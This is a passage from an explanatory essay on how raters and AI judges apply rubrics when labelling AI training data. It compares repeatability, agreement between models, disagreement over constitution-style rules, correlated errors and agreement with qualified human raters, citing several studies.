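Kraus and Kroll describe a case where rigid criteria went wrong. UCLA researchers classifying violence on television concentrated on getting their coders to agree, and they succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll conclude that for subjective concepts, researchers should rely more on what people already understand by a word and less on exhaustive definitions. Laux and colleagues accept that rules can be harmful where pluralism is valuable, and that standards let experts use their expertise.

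Making raters consistent also means choosing whose reading everyone must apply. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing a single belief may disregard minorities if marginalised people have no part in the choice. Academic habits make this more likely. A dataset curator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" in subjective tasks, yet reviewers may still take low agreement as a sign of poor data. A uniform rubric can also serve some users worse than others. If it always favours letters, a tenant who wants to understand the law will be disappointed every time.

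Letting raters use discretion probably doesn't help this tenant either, because standard training mostly follows the majority anyway. Preserving disagreement in the labels therefore seems worthwhile only if the developer also uses a method that can represent it. Otherwise the developer gets noisier data and still serves only the majority.

Both arguments can apply to different questions about the same answer. The organisation can give raters strict criteria for whether the boiler answer states the law correctly, and separately ask which kind of answer they would rather receive. Even with strict criteria, it can let raters say when the rubric doesn't fit. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends an "unsure/unclear" option and space for comments, so a rater could follow the word limit and still report that the extra sentence was about carbon monoxide.

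## Do AI judges apply a rubric more consistently than people?

Developers increasingly have a language model, called an AI judge, apply a rubric instead of paying people to do it. This avoids the inconsistency that arises when people get tired or lose interest. Even if a model repeated its own judgments perfectly, though, it could disagree with other models, and several models could agree with one another but differ from people who know the subject.

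### Does a model repeat its own judgment?

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so one model can judge the same answer differently on two runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that pair. The models gave the same verdict every time on eight or ten of the pairs, but on eight others more than 20% of their verdicts differed from the most common one.

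The pairs were chosen to be close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so models would probably be more consistent on ordinary pairs. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers, so some changes may come from a preference for the first answer. Even so, based on these figures, two runs would agree at least three quarters of the time. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices after three days, although they judged different pairs from the models.

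Repeatability varies a lot between models and tasks. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times with identical settings. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two conversations, the highest alpha was 0.56.

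Some newer models seem more consistent between runs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report that two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 rubric items. They also tested the Decider, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. It gave identical verdicts on every repeated item, though the two runs were only minutes apart.

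Developers can remove most of the randomness by making a model always choose the most probable next word, but this doesn't make its judgments more accurate. On the summary task, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that Qwen 3's accuracy was 79.2% with this setting, 79.4% on an average run without it, and 80.6% when they took the majority verdict of three runs.

Random variation in a judge's scores matters less when they are averaged over many items. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, ran one judge ten times on 200 items per task. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the range between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

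### Five models and 56 rules

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models interpret the same rule the same way. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models into requirements that begin "Your response must". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling doesn't explain their disagreements.

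On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. This happened in 94% of conversations for a rule that responses must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other protections, and in 86% for a rule that they must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". It happened least often for rules about opposing torture and cruelty (24%) and respecting freedom of thought (21%).

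Unanimity among five judges is a demanding test, but 94% is about the rate that five coin tosses would produce.

The models seem to have read the equality rule differently but consistently, rather than guessing. In a separate test, He and colleagues told one of the five, Qwen2.5, to interpret the rules in various ways, and its judgments on the equality rule hardly changed. The models' readings probably differed because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a user wants help with a spreadsheet, a model that takes the rule literally will decide that the response fails, while one that treats the rule as irrelevant will decide that it complies.

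He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy. If p is the share of judges who say yes, then:

Entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With five judges, entropy is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. The researchers averaged it over all the conversations. Unlike kappa, entropy doesn't correct for chance agreement, so it can be low simply because nearly every response gets the same label.

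### Telling the models how to interpret a rule

Courts have conventions for reading statutes, and He and colleagues turned twelve of these into instructions for a model. The "narrow" instruction is to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. The "broad" one is to serve the rule's purpose even if that means departing from the words. Others are more specific, such as treating anything missing from a list as deliberately excluded.

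Models still lean towards one reading when given neither instruction. In conversations where the narrow and broad instructions led to opposite verdicts, all five models' verdicts without either instruction matched the broad reading more often overall. But for a few rules, including one about avoiding offence to non-Western cultures, verdicts from most of the models matched the narrow reading more often.

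The researchers then gave all five models the same instruction and measured entropy over 5,000 conversations. To reduce computing costs, they tested only the five most disputed rules.

| What the rule requires | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
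| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Most instructions reduced disagreement, but none worked best for every rule, and the broad instruction slightly increased disagreement about human control. Even the best instruction left a good deal of disagreement on every rule. Rules that started with less disagreement had less room to improve.

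Lower entropy also doesn't mean better judgments. Telling all five models to answer no every time would reduce it to zero.

### Rewriting the rules

He and colleagues also tried changing the rules. They used only Qwen2.5, prompted it with each of the twelve instructions, and counted each version as a separate interpreter. They then chose the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most.

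A smaller model then rewrote the rules in two ways. In the simpler method, the researchers showed it three disputed conversations and it proposed ten new versions of a rule. They kept the version with the lowest entropy and repeated this until the improvement fell below 0.01, for at most ten rounds. In the other method, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for low entropy and 20% for similarity to the original wording.

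The researchers selected the five revisions below because they had low entropy and most of the seven people who checked them found no substantial change in meaning. All of them came from the reinforcement learning method.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.27 | 0.03 |
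| Privacy and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Freedom of thought | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Long-term risks | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.34 | 0.02 |

These very large reductions held up on 5,000 conversations that the researchers hadn't used to rewrite the rules. But part of the improvement may come from making the rules trivial to apply. A response that helps with a spreadsheet arguably fails a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture, but it clearly satisfies a rule not to promote it, as almost every ordinary response would. A developer who wanted responses to speak out against torture would lose that requirement under the new wording.

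The simpler method failed more obviously, turning the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safe behaviour. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the rule now has little to do with risks to humanity. The seven people who checked the revisions gave this one an average score of −0.86, on a scale where −1 means that everyone found a significant change, so six of them may have spotted the change easily.

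The experiment also doesn't show that different models would agree on the revised rules. How much one model's readings vary across twelve instructions is a poor predictor of how much different models disagree. The five models disagreed most about the equality rule, yet it was among the rules on which Qwen2.5's twelve readings differed least. The researchers rewrote the rules about torture and freedom of thought because Qwen2.5's readings of them differed, although the five models disagreed less about these rules than about any others.

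### Four judges of legal answers

Models can agree almost perfectly when the criterion is easy to observe. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used four AI judges to label 2,400 answers to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each answer was supposed to rely on a set of retrieved passages, some of which didn't contain the information needed. The judges first decided whether each answer attempted the question, declined it or was unusable, then labelled the attempted answers on three further criteria.

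| Criterion | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Answer behaviour: did it attempt the question? | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Faithfulness: do the passages support it? | 84.3% | 0.379 |
| Correctness: does it match the reference answer? | 94.2% | 0.771 |
| Completeness: does it include the essential conditions? | 91.5% | 0.722 |

Kappa for faithfulness was low partly because 86% of the labels were "fully supported", which makes chance agreement high. The judges also had to distinguish full from partial support, which takes more judgment than noticing a refusal.

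Franzone and colleagues turned one judge's labels into 1,220 preference pairs. They compared answers on behaviour first, then on faithfulness, correctness and completeness, stopping at the first difference. When they rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer, 1.2% reversed, and the rest presumably became ties.

This stability comes mostly from the easy criterion, answer behaviour. It alone decided 957 of the pairs, and 99.8% of those kept their direction. The published totals imply that only about 62% of the other 263 pairs did. Choosing a different judge would therefore barely change the labels on when to decline a question, but would noticeably change those on what makes an attempted answer good. Legal experts wrote the questions and reference answers, but none checked the judges' labels.

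### Do models make the same mistakes?

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks if they share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared AI judges' choices with trusted labels and calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. They converted the average correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

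They made ten judges by giving five small open models two different prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. (This describes how much information the judges provide about an average error rate, and doesn't predict how accurate their majority vote will be.)

Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs from RewardBench, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies may not reduce this overlap much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, however, the errors of leading models from different companies were about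 as correlated as those of three of Google's Gemini models.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the trusted labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right will appear to have made the same error. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the labels and found little effect on the ten weaker judges. Wrong labels should matter more for the strongest models, because those models make few errors and wrong labels would account for a larger share of them.

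### Do they agree with qualified people?

Rao and Callison-Burch compared AI judges with people on about 5,000 rubric items from seven benchmarks. On yes-or-no checks of students' chemistry answers, three language models matched teaching assistants' labels 76% to 79% of the time.

For criteria with several levels, the researchers used seven sets of items, including essays and chatbot conversations. In every set, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For essays by English learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels. Still, in four of the six sets with several human raters, the judges agreed with the human labels at least as well as one rater typically agreed with the others.

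The judges also tended to score more severely than people. The human raters put 36.3% of the essay scores in the top two levels, while the three language models and Jev, another model that returns probabilities, each put at most 4.2% there. These four judges scored lower than people on average in six of the seven sets. The Decider was an exception, and one version of it matched the essay labels almost as often as the human raters matched one another.

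Some of this difference may not be severity, because the human raters and the models didn't have quite the same rubric. The human raters had each benchmark's original instructions, while the models had a version the researchers wrote. The human raters may also have learned unwritten conventions, such as how good a learner's essay must be to earn the top score.

To look for shared mistakes, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors Jev made most confidently in each set. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. But the human raters had also disagreed on most of these items, where the models may have shared a reasonable minority reading.

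### One model in place of many raters

Replacing a team of raters with one model removes the differences between raters. The model grades every answer with the same severity, apart from any random variation between runs, so a developer can compare scores without having several raters label the same items. If the model misreads the rubric, the developer can edit the prompt and relabel the whole dataset, which would usually cost too much with people.

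The disadvantage is that any misreading now affects every label. In the earlier example, the ready-to-send letter won 60% of the votes against the explanation, so the reward model scored the letter only 0.41 higher. If a single AI judge always prefers the letter, the letter wins every comparison, and nothing in the labels limits how large its lead can grow. If the judge reads the rubric the other way, the explanation wins every time, even though most people wanted the letter. Running the judge 50 times and taking the majority verdict would remove random variation but would not change how the judge reads the rubric.

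When an AI judge misreads a vague criterion, the error is harder to detect than with a human team, whose disagreements would have drawn attention to the problem.

Small changes can unintentionally alter how an AI judge applies a rubric. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt but kept its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases tested. Companies also update their models, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn that later requests under the same model name may return different verdicts. A developer who labels half of a dataset in spring and half in autumn could therefore be using two versions of the model without knowing it.

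Using several models restores some variety. Buyl and colleagues found that models differ in how they apply the same principles, so adding a second model may reveal a doubtful reading of a principle. Hossain and colleagues got the most independent evidence from a mix of strong and weak models, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, slightly below the 93.3% for the three strongest models from different companies. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel significantly more accurate than its best member.

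Adding more AI judges can't reveal a mistake they all share. To find shared mistakes, the developer needs labels from qualified people on at least a sample of the items. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a sample to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared errors before combining the votes.
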